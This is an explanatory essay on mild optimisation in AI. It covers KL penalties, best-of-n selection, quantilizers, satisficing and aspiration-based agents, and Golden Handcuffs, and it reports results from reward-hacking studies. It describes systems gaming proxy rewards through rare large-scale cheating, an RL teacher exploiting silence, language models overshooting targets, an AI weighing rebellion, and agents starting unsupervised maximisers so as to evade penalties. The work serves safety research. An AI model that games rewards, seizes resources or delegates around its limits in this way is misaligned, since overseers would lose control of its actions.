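If the reward has a heavy tail, a system can raise its average reward with very little KL divergence by cheating rarely but on a huge scale. Suppose that the counter sometimes fails in ordinary use, and that the chance of a reading above t is 1/t³ for large t. A system that causes readings above 100 once in 100 orders raises its average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If it instead causes readings above 10,000 once in 10,000 orders, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. It behaves normally in the other 9,999 orders, so it makes no more paperclips than before. With a light tail, where the chance of a reading above t is, for example, e^(−t), both strategies raise the average by about 1 and have a divergence of about 1 nat.

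Kwa and colleagues proved that lowering β raises true value without limit when the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. The independence condition is as important as the light tails. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of true value and its errors are light-tailed, but errors occur only among middling answers. The highest scores then come from middling answers whose errors raise their scores, so extreme selection yields no improvement.

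Selection by threshold can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If an agent accepts any option whose reward exceeds t, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the reference average as t rises. Quantilizers with a very small q have the same problem. Their limit on harm still holds, but they may take on extra risk without gaining any true value over the reference.

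These results show that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more often produce other policies. They tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 16,000 answers from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards from the larger model, and found none that would raise the average reward much without a large KL divergence. If 1 per cent of answers used the best input they found, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The search covered only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a light-tailed reward is indirect evidence about the error.

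Capping the reward prevents this failure. If the designers cap the counter's score at 1, plan C goes back to 0.2 per cent at β = 0.1. But a cap can introduce a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its designers clipped its rewards.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also select after training, by generating n answers and returning the one that scores highest. This is the same process as drawing from Ortega and Braun's urn, with answers in place of balls, and it closely resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In the paperclip example, the best of 10 ordinary plans is C or D about 1 per cent of the time, as with the 0.1-quantilizer. The quantilizer chooses B the rest of the time, while best-of-10 chooses B in 64 per cent of orders and A in 35 per cent.

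Best-of-n can choose only from the n answers it draws, and the chance of drawing any given answer is at most n times its probability in the reference model. Best-of-n therefore multiplies expected harm by at most n, the same limit as for the quantilizer. Its choices rank lower on average, though, because about a third of them fall outside the top 1/n. For n = 10, the average choice is at the 91st percentile of the reference model's answers, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer.

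KL divergence doesn't show this common limit. If every answer has a different score, best-of-10 is about 1.4 nats from the reference and the quantilizer about 2.3, even though both can make the worst answers up to 10 times as likely. The divergence is an average, but designers who fear a rare disaster need to know the largest factor by which any answer can become more likely.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that, under conditions best-of-n meets, the true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall as n grows. They call the turning point in the last case the hacking threshold. Hacking is inevitable only for some relations between proxy and true reward, although their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

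The threshold can come early. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile on the proxy, written as a fraction, except that the top 5 per cent are cheats with no value. A single answer is then worth 0.45 on average, while the best of 4 by proxy score is worth 0.62, the best of 10 is worth 0.52 and the best of 50 is worth 0.07. If only 1 per cent of answers are cheats, the average peaks at about the best of 10.

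Khalaf and colleagues wrote a program, HedgeTune, that finds this peak from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer rule, which draws n answers and chooses among them at random, favouring higher scores. In a test on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward in the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, the tuned soft rule gave around 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n.

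Khalaf and colleagues then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement, and used them to rank 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, and tuning stopped the selection near the peak. In others, the proxy was so poor that it was best not to select at all. The method needs true scores for calibration, but designers use a proxy because those scores are scarce. Khalaf and colleagues suggest paying once for a more expensive judge, but any flaw in that judge carries over to the threshold.

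### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Instead of limiting n, designers can lower the scores they have least reason to trust. *From Curiosity to Caution*, from April 2026, uses the rule

adjusted score = reward − λ × uncertainty.

The researchers estimate uncertainty by training a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the answer's score is lowered. They call this a pessimistic estimate.

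A language model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers per question, and the small network was trained only on GSM8K's primary-school problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Rule for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
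| Lowest uncertainty, ignoring reward | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K at 512 answers, pessimism adds 9.6 percentage points. *From Curiosity to Caution* also highlights a gain of 15.5 per cent, but this figure is relative and compares the new method's peak with the old method's final score.

On the two harder sets, the most familiar answer was right more often than the one with the best adjusted score, so using the reward model's scores did more harm than good. Familiarity is a rather crude guide, though. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the adjustment dropped it to 996th, probably in part because the answer wasn't in the required format. A correct answer in an unusual format might fall just as far.

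### When the reference is only an imitation

A KL penalty keeps the system near the reference model, but the designers' trust is in the people the model imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the model and those people becomes dangerous in new situations. A careful imitator that has never seen people face some event cannot rule out many of the things they might do. It therefore gives some probability to actions that no person would take, and a system seeking reward can exploit them.

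The proof uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people act identically until some new event, then do whatever earns the most reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer. Both hypotheses fit all observations before the event equally well, so the imitator must keep giving the variant some weight. If the variant needs 20 extra bits, switching to near-maximal reward adds a one-off divergence of about 20 bits (14 nats), however long the system carries on afterwards.

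More training data hardly helps, because it does not rule out the variants for events that have still never happened. The idealised imitator cannot exist in practice, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a language model to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of a student's replies, with a limit on the KL divergence over the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would too. The first few silences used up most of the 20 nats. After those, the reference model also assigned a high probability to silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

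With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same, but less reliably. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89 per cent with the 20-nat version. The teacher was just as silent in longer conversations, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total divergence. They used a hard limit because a fixed β had failed in the same way as in the paperclip example. Once the teacher found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and with a larger penalty the teacher never learned anything.

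The experiment supports only part of the theory, because the failure was harmless and appeared in a handful of training runs, and because silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with reward. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible hypothesis assigns to it. Actions that people never take then get a probability of zero, as long as the true hypothesis is among the credible ones. The imitator uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

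### A steeper penalty

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how unusual an action is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

χ² = Σ P(a) × (P(a)/p(a) − 1).

Choosing plan C every time gives a KL divergence of 7 nats but a χ² divergence of about 1,110. With a χ² penalty, the system maximises expected reward − λ√χ². Here λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. When the altered counter reports 3, λ is about 0.09 and the system chooses C in about 2 per cent of orders, compared with almost all orders under the KL penalty at β = 0.1. A weaker correlation keeps the system closer to the reference (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026).

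Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations a system reaches, not just the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy favoured cheaper care, slightly smaller insulin doses looked almost normal at each step but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives true rewards, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
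|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, and the new one did best in each row. But the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which designers cannot do in practice. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing situations adds nothing to comparing actions, and the remaining gain of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

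### Cleverness or novelty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty in training. It is uncertain how far this still holds for reasoning models. When a program checks each answer against a known solution, a strange answer with a high score is usually right, so the penalty prevents fewer errors and may keep the model from learning a better way of reasoning. This is a fair argument for dropping the penalty in mathematics, but a weak one where a model can rewrite the tests used to score its work.

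Where developers do keep the penalty, it restrains novelty. Like the penalty for surprise, it applies equally to straightening the bent guide and seizing more machines, and at β = 0.1 the system would do each about twice in 10,000 orders. The silent teacher's exploit took no cleverness, whereas a brilliant plan incurs almost no penalty if the reference model would probably have produced it too. A more capable reference model therefore allows the system more cleverness at the same β, along with any exploits the reference has already learned.

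## Aiming for enough

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far a system can go in search of a higher score, but a higher score still counts as better. Some researchers see this as the real fault. They want a goal to count as met once the score reaches a certain level, so that going further gains nothing.

The oldest version of this idea is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's 1956 term for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Nick Bostrom later considered it as a design for AI in *Superintelligence*. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score passes a threshold.

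In the paperclip example, a threshold of 0.95 rules out only plan E, and the system takes whichever of A, B, C and D it generates first. If it generates plans as often as people with ordinary habits would follow them, it chooses C or D about once in 700 orders, exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.7. If all five plans are equally likely to be generated first, it chooses C or D half the time. If its planning software lists the highest-scoring plans first, it always chooses D, as a maximiser would. So a threshold allows mild behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because C and D have the highest readings and pass any threshold that an honest plan can pass.

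A satisficer does avoid endlessly checking the batch of 1,000 paperclips. If the threshold applies to the probability of success, a plan with a 0.95 chance of success already meets it, so the system has no reason to check again. But a designer who asks for "between 990 and 1,010 paperclips" and lets the system make that outcome as likely as possible has built a maximiser again.

### Targets with an upper end

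Designers can also add an upper limit. A range of 0.94 to 0.995 for measured success allows A and B but excludes C and D, at least when the system must choose a single plan. SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents that work towards such targets, which it calls aspirations. Its main premise is that nobody should let a very capable AI maximise any function of the state of the world.

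The agent starts with a model of its task, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Each action adds to a running total, such as a number of apples. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total equal a given number. Before acting, it works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals that each action can lead to. It then repeats four steps.

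1. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if the action can achieve it on average, and otherwise the nearest average that the action can achieve.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
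4. It acts, sees what happens, and sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now possible.

In an example from SatisfIA, an agent can walk to a market, take public transport there, or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while public transport does so two times in three. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. On average, it can get between 3 and 6 apples by walking, between 2 and 4 by public transport, and none by staying at home.

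Suppose the target is 3 apples. If the agent walks, 3 is the bottom of the range, so it buys one pack and always comes home with 3 apples. If it takes public transport, 3 is halfway between 2 and 4. If it reaches the market, its new target is then halfway between 3 and 6, so it tosses a coin to decide between one pack and two. It comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each a third of the time, and so also meets the target on average.

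With a target of one apple, the agent might toss a coin to decide whether to stay at home or take public transport, and buy one pack if it reaches the market. It then averages one apple but never comes home with exactly one.

SatisfIA proves that this procedure always meets the target if the model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals possible at the start. The proof works backwards from the final step and relies on the fact that the mixing in step 3 and the rescaling in step 4 both preserve the average. A similar proof covers targets that are ranges.

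The guarantee is weak by itself because it concerns only averages. An agent could also meet it by tossing one weighted coin at the start and then maximising or minimising throughout, depending on the result. If someone asked such an agent to restore the pre-industrial climate and measured success by global mean temperature, it might choose at random whether to cause an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. In the paperclip factory, a system with a target of 0.95 could seize every machine for 95 orders out of 100 and do nothing for the other five.

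### Using the freedom that a target leaves

Safety therefore depends on how the agent picks its candidates in step 2. Usually only one action, or very few, maximises a score, but many meet a target. The agent can choose safer actions from among these, if its designers can specify what makes an action safer.

Simple criteria did badly. SatisfIA considers an agent that must collect 14 apples in a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. When the agent used a criterion for avoiding targets near the edge of what was still possible, it harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. When it used one for avoiding large harvests, it did nothing for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on the last two. With both criteria, it harvested six apples on the first day, four on the second and two on the third. These criteria take only the next step into account, so the project also developed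 some that cover the whole task.

One of these is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. The agent calculates it backwards from the end, using

H(situation) = ln Σ exp(H(situation, action)),

where the sum runs over the available actions and H(situation, action) includes any randomness in what follows. Eight buttons that reliably lead to eight different final results give ln 8, or 3 bits. This is the same value as for empowerment, and it likewise ignores how much harm each button can do. Unlike empowerment, disordering potential also rises when an action sets off something random, such as a fire that could spread in many directions.

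SatisfIA advises against minimising any such criterion, because designers will probably have forgotten some aspect of safety, which would make the combined criteria another misspecified objective. Instead, the agent should choose at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen. This is a sensible response to the problem of the pink car.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. For example, someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. With two measures, the algorithm finds three reference policies whose average results form a triangle around an acceptable point. At each step it picks one action by whatever safety criteria the designers choose, and several others that can bring the average back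 towards the target. It then gives the first action as much probability as the target allows.

The calculation takes fairly little computing time. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model, and the time per step grows only polynomially with the number of measures. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in tests on random environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

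Limits on the averages of more measures still don't limit what the system does in each order. Suppose paperclip designers require an average reading of 0.94 to 0.995 and an average time of 1 to 5 hours. A system that otherwise follows plan A can then choose D at most three times in 10,000, because each use of D takes so long. But it can alter the counter in just over half of its orders, as long as it follows A in the rest. Designers can instead limit the probability of any particular event they think to list, such as an altered counter, to 1 in 10,000.

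The upper limit removes the direct reward for extra certainty, but the criteria for choosing actions can give the agent another reason to seek it. One natural criterion, keeping the total from varying much, would favour walking to the market over taking public transport. An agent that minimised this variation would have a reason to remove every remaining risk from the walk. Using the criterion only as a mild preference reduces the problem. The theorem also assumes that the agent's model is correct. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with an imperfect model might seek information to improve it, and unless that search is limited, the agent has another reason to keep checking.

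There is little evidence from agents that learn. The project began by adapting temporal-difference methods, the family that includes Q-learning, but soon ran into problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with aspirations. Heitzig then switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments suggesting that learning can work with a single measure, but give no figures. The approach requires designers to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from whatever the system learns, which rules out using a single large network such as a language model.

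### Risk aversion

A designer can also keep the maximiser and change how much it values large gains. With diminishing marginal utility, each extra unit of what an agent wants is worth less than the one before. The Forethought essay "Risk-averse AIs" proposes giving AI systems this kind of utility.

Suppose x units of resources are worth x/(x + 1) to an AI. One unit is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9 and a billion are worth almost 1. If people offer the AI one unit for cooperating, it will prefer that to a 40 per cent chance of seizing a billion, because the offer is worth 0.5 and the gamble only about 0.4. An AI that valued every unit equally would take the gamble.

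The protection depends on rebellion being risky. In this example, the AI rebels once its chance of success passes 50 per cent, or 90 per cent if the payment is nine units. According to the essay, its condition will not hold for AIs powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success, but should hold for earlier ones. One reader objected that this would remove warning shots, since the first AI to rebel would be one that nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI could accept payment for showing compelling evidence that it or others were misaligned, which would warn people similarly without the damage.

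One of the essay's authors distinguished the proposal from quantilizing by pointing out that diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximising expected utility. A quantilizer deliberately passes over the top-ranked plan most of the time, whereas a risk-averse agent looks for the best plan as hard as any other maximiser, but its utility function makes extreme gambles less attractive. The risk-averse agent needs no base distribution, but it also has no protection against a flawed score, so it would still choose Plan C if it cared about the counter.

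Diminishing marginal utility would not by itself stop an AI from using up the world's resources to be sure that it had finished its task, though another reader suggested it would. If the task can only succeed or fail, there are just two outcomes to value, so changing the shape of the utility curve between them makes no difference, and the system still prefers a 0.999999 chance of success to a 0.99 chance.

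Risk aversion can even make an AI pursue certainty harder. If the AI above has nine units and a 10 per cent risk of losing them all, it would give up about 4.7 units to remove that risk, whereas an agent that valued every unit equally would give up only 0.9. The AI stops checking only if the checks use resources that it values for itself, and then it faces a resource penalty.

### Golden Handcuffs

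*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also describes an agent with little to gain and much to lose. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it expects familiar behaviour to keep earning them. But it cannot rule out that something unprecedented would bring −L for ever, so it avoids new behaviour.

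The agent maximises expected reward most of the time, but hands control to a mentor, a trusted person or AI policy, when its own estimate of future value falls to −1 or below. Since ordinary rewards never exceed 1, this happens whenever the agent assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to receiving −L from then on. If L is 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough. The mentor acts until the estimate recovers. The agent also hands over control at random, so that it can learn from what mentors do. It does this at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and these handovers slowly get longer.

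According to the capability theorem, the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows hardly faster than T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps, although constant factors could make the true number much larger. Reaching this level can also take a very long time. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before it, each random handover to a mentor lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are still in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps. This falls to about 4 per cent after a trillion steps.

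The safety theorem concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program and C is a fixed constant, the optimising policy will never cause E before a mentor has done so. The reason is that the agent considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, including one in which everything stays the same until E happens and every later reward is −L. The simpler E is to describe, the more weight this hypothesis has. In Cohen's earlier work on imitation, hypotheses of this kind were the danger, but here they make the agent cautious.

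This partly addresses the problem of endless checking. The agent is still a maximiser and would count a batch again if that raised its expected reward. But "someone has counted this batch four times" is a simple event, so if no mentor has ever counted a batch more than three times and L is large enough, the agent will not be the first to count one a fourth time. The protection wears off if the event becomes common, because the theorem limits how early the agent can cause an event, not how often it can cause one that already has many precedents.

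The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it could not be the first to achieve a result beyond its mentors if a short program could recognise that result. Every extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the L that designers need, and a larger L makes the agent hand over to its mentors more readily. Ebtekar and Cohen have no experiments to show whether any setting is both safe and useful, and no computer can run the exact agent. The guarantee also requires that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created.

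### Do language models stop at a target?

All these designs assume that designers can make an agent follow its stated target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models follow a target when told about it in a prompt. The test put two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through four simple text simulations. Each model ran every simulation 10 times, for 100 steps each time, and was shown its past actions and rewards throughout.

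| Simulation | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest food without exhausting the supply | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| One target | Keep a bodily measure near a set level | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent measures near their levels | Both drove one measure far above its level in some trials |
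| Two growing totals | Divide up to 10 units a step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both tended to put everything into one goal |

The second and third simulations test homeostasis, keeping a quantity within a healthy range, as a body does with its temperature. In one trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini began increasing its consumption by five units at almost every step. By the end it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the measure stood 10,978 above its target of 100. The penalty was about 110,000 points per step, while consuming 325 units earned only 325 points.

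In a trial with two growing totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards. Near the end, 10 units earned about 1 point there but would have earned more than 6 at the neglected goal. The model was also losing about 450 points a step because of the imbalance. In a separate account of the same work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models usually did not recover once they had switched to this kind of behaviour. Telling them that balance was beneficial improved the results considerably but did not end the failures.

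Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the logs with examples of each type of failure, but no overall failure rates. Some trials went well from start to finish, and many others went well for tens of steps before the model drifted. The prompts also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", an odd instruction in a test of restraint.

These models were probably not maximising anything. A maximiser of the stated rewards would have stopped eating and balanced the two goals, since both failures carried very large penalties. The steady increase of five units looks more like a model continuing a number pattern, one of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer, though they make no firm claim about the cause. The behaviour still shows that a model can handle a bounded goal correctly for dozens of steps and then overshoot it without limit. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak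 evidence of how often stronger models would fail.

Some language models also tried too hard in *SimulCost* (2026), a newer benchmark in which they choose the settings for physics simulations and every attempt adds to the total computation. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an adequate result early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although its instructions said that all attempts would count. Other models chose much finer settings than the task needed. One model made the opposite mistake, accepting a result because the calculation had settled on an answer and ignoring signs that something was physically wrong.

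## Whether mildness lasts when a system can delegate or change itself

Even a system that reliably stops at its target could hand its job to another system that doesn't, or rewrite itself so that it no longer stops. Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the low-impact proposal, made this argument about satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). If U is the score and E its expected value, then in general

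E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that passes its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the job to that. Both options pass the threshold, and for a system that can edit its own code the second may be much simpler. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-written rules against every version of this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

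The inequality shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title's. One reader objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Another described a game show in which a satisficer does have a reason. Sally accepts any option with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will hold out for 10, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Rewriting herself is therefore the only acceptable choice, unless she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, in which case she behaves like a maximiser anyway.

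The example depends on how one defines a satisficer. If Sally puts no value on a tenth paperclip, she expects a score of 8.5 either way and has no reason to change. But then she is already a maximiser of a score that stops rising at 9. Armstrong and the reader who raised this point agreed on what each kind of agent would do, and that their disagreement was mostly about the name.

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of building a successor that decides as it does, and reflectively stable if it would build only such successors. On his account, a satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it would accept another satisficer as its successor but might also accept a maximiser. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) argues that satisficers aren't even consistent, because in cases like Sally's they prefer to change. Stability isn't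 a virtue in itself. If an agent wants only paperclips, its goal is stable, because it would build only other agents that want paperclips.

### Why a second system can count as little effort

A mild system should avoid unreasonable effort, but starting a powerful system may take very little effort. If suitable software already exists, a one-line instruction is enough. The first system then stops, as its designers wanted, but the second keeps counting paperclips. A reader of Armstrong's essay thought this was the more realistic danger, since the second system might continue unsupervised after the first, a satisficer, had met its goal.

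A system can also maximise at some intermediate step without building a whole new agent, because taking the top item of a ranked list is no more work for a program than taking a random item from the top tenth.

A penalty on the first system's intelligence or computation therefore has to cover any systems it starts, and any that those start in turn. It is hard to say where the penalty should stop. If it covers all the optimisation that a plan uses, the system is penalised for ordering wire from a supplier with a well-run warehouse. If it leaves out systems that already exist, the paperclip system can hand its work to one of those. Delegation also shouldn't always count as a failure, because a mild system that starts another mild system may still be doing what its designers asked.

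Suppose the paperclip system has a sixth option, plan F, which is to spend three minutes starting a second system that maximises measured success and carries out plan D. People with ordinary habits choose F once in 100,000 orders. The table compares F with carrying out D directly.

| Restraint | D carried out directly | D through a second system |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
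| Surprise of the plan | 13.3 bits | 16.6 bits |
| Hours, first system only | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Hours, both systems | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance with a 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | Passes | Passes |
| Target range of 0.94 to 0.995 | Only as part of a mixture | Only as part of a mixture |

Among the intelligence penalties, the one on optimisation power is unaffected by delegation because it depends only on the outcome. This is an advantage, but the measure still has other faults. Universal intelligence also covers what an agent achieves through helpers, but designers will underestimate it if they test the agent without them. An agent can lower a penalty on its empowerment by delegating. If the system it delegates to takes no further orders, the agent has made a single yes-or-no choice,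 worth at most one bit, and may have little influence afterwards. Delegation can also lower an agent's MEG score if researchers add it up over the agent's decisions, because one purposeful choice followed by idling scores less than 100 purposeful choices.

Delegation lowers a resource penalty the most when the penalty counts only the first system's time. At 0.01 per hour, plan F, which delegates, then scores 0.9995, more than every other plan, including the one that alters the counter. If the penalty counts both systems' time, F scores about −99. But the first system has to predict that time before it starts the second. If it wrongly predicts a total of three hours, F appears to score 0.97, more than the 0.96 for honest plan B, and the second system has no reason of its own to stop at three.

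A KL penalty makes F less likely than D as long as delegation is rare in the reference model. Always choosing F gives a divergence of 11.5 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 1.15, more than a batch is worth. But the penalty applies only to the act of delegating. If a system carried out a strange 1,000-step plan itself, and each step had a probability of one half under the reference model, the divergence would be 693 nats. If a second system took those steps, the first system's divergence would still be only 11.5 nats. A job worth 10 points would then justify delegating the plan but not carrying it out directly. The steeper χ² measure gives about 100,000 for always choosing F, so it discourages delegation far more, but it doesn't count the second system's actions either.

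### Targets with an upper end

A threshold on expected score does not stop an agent from becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser passes any threshold that can be passed. A range gives more protection, as Armstrong argued in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). A maximiser can overshoot a range, so agents that need their expected score to fall inside one have no general reason to become maximisers.

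As with D, they can still use one by choosing F in most orders and doing nothing in the rest. Armstrong identifies this mixture of extreme effort and deliberate waste as the design's failure mode.

Such agents can also be unstable because they may have a reason to rewrite themselves to have circular preferences. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, one is removed at random, and the agent needs an expected score strictly between 4 and 6. If 0 and 4 remain, no choice or mixture of choices gets above 4. But before the removal, the agent could meet its target by rewriting itself to choose 0 over 4, 4 over 11 and 11 over 0, which gives an expected score of 5. The rewritten agent wouldn't be a maximiser, but its designers would have trouble predicting what it does next.

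### Would a quantilizer stay a quantilizer?

MIRI presents quantilizers as a possible answer to the objection that maximising is often a good way to satisfice. Maximising isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximiser is "bizarre" under the base distribution, the quantilizer will avoid it, even when it would raise the expected score. If the base distribution gives such delegation a probability of 0.00001, a 0.1-quantilizer will delegate at most once in 10,000 choices on average.

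That may still be too often. A system that makes 10,000 such choices, each at the limit, has a 63 per cent chance of starting at least one maximiser, and one may be too many if nobody can switch it off. The reply also requires evidence that the base probability is so low. Designers would have to examine about 300,000 independent ordinary orders, and find none that starts a maximiser, to be 95 per cent confident that the probability is no higher than 0.00001.

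Another objection is that an agent judging itself by expected score gains by removing its random choices, since a random mixture of options can have the highest expected score only if every option in it does. For example, the 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.990 in measured success, while a maximiser gets 0.999999. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* answers this objection by changing the agent's goal. The agent treats its score as permanently unreliable and assumes only that the score's average error over the base distribution is at most ε. It then judges each way of acting by the worst case this assumption allows.

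With ε at 0.001, if the agent always chooses D, the worst case is that all the error falls on D. As D has a base probability of 0.0001, the worst-case value is about 1 − 0.001/0.0001, or −9. For always choosing F it is about −99. The 0.1-quantilizer's worst case is still 0.980, so by this standard the agent has no incentive to become a maximiser. A theorem in the essay extends this result to agents that learn as they go. There is a way to update the goal after each observation so that, judged from the start, switching to another goal never does better. Updating this way requires the agent to keep track of what it would have done in situations that never arose.

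This is a good answer to the claim that random choice can never survive self-modification, but it leaves the harder part, making dangerous delegation rare, to the base distribution. The assumption about the average error already implies that such delegation is rare. If starting a maximiser is as bad as losing 100 batches, the average error can be 0.001 only if the base probability of starting one is at most 0.001/100, or 0.00001.

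People cannot edit their own way of deciding as a program can, so records of human work contain almost no self-modification. They do contain a lot of delegation. The records are also changing, because coding agents in 2025 and 2026 often start other agents during ordinary work, giving each one a part of the job and collecting the results. Suppose a designer takes the base distribution from such agents, and one plan in ten involves starting another agent. If those plans score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer can start another agent every time.

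The strict form of the premise may survive, because starting an ordinary helper differs from starting a maximiser. But the two can differ by only a few words of instruction. If one in 1,000 of those helpers receives an order to make certain of the result by any means, and acts on it, the base probability of dangerous delegation is 0.0001, ten times the figure in the reply. The plan-surprise penalty has the same weakness, since it penalises delegation less as delegation becomes more common.

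### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

The guarantee also weakens when one quantilizer chooses another as its helper, because their factors multiply. The same thing happens when a single system quantilizes each of its choices separately.

Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* studies a design that repeats this step on purpose. People supply a trusted distribution over question-answering systems and an initial way of scoring them. A quantilizer uses these to select systems, which then propose a better distribution and scoring method for the next round. The process continues until another round changes nothing. The attraction is that people don't have to specify a perfect goal at any level, since later rounds can reinterpret the feedback people gave earlier.

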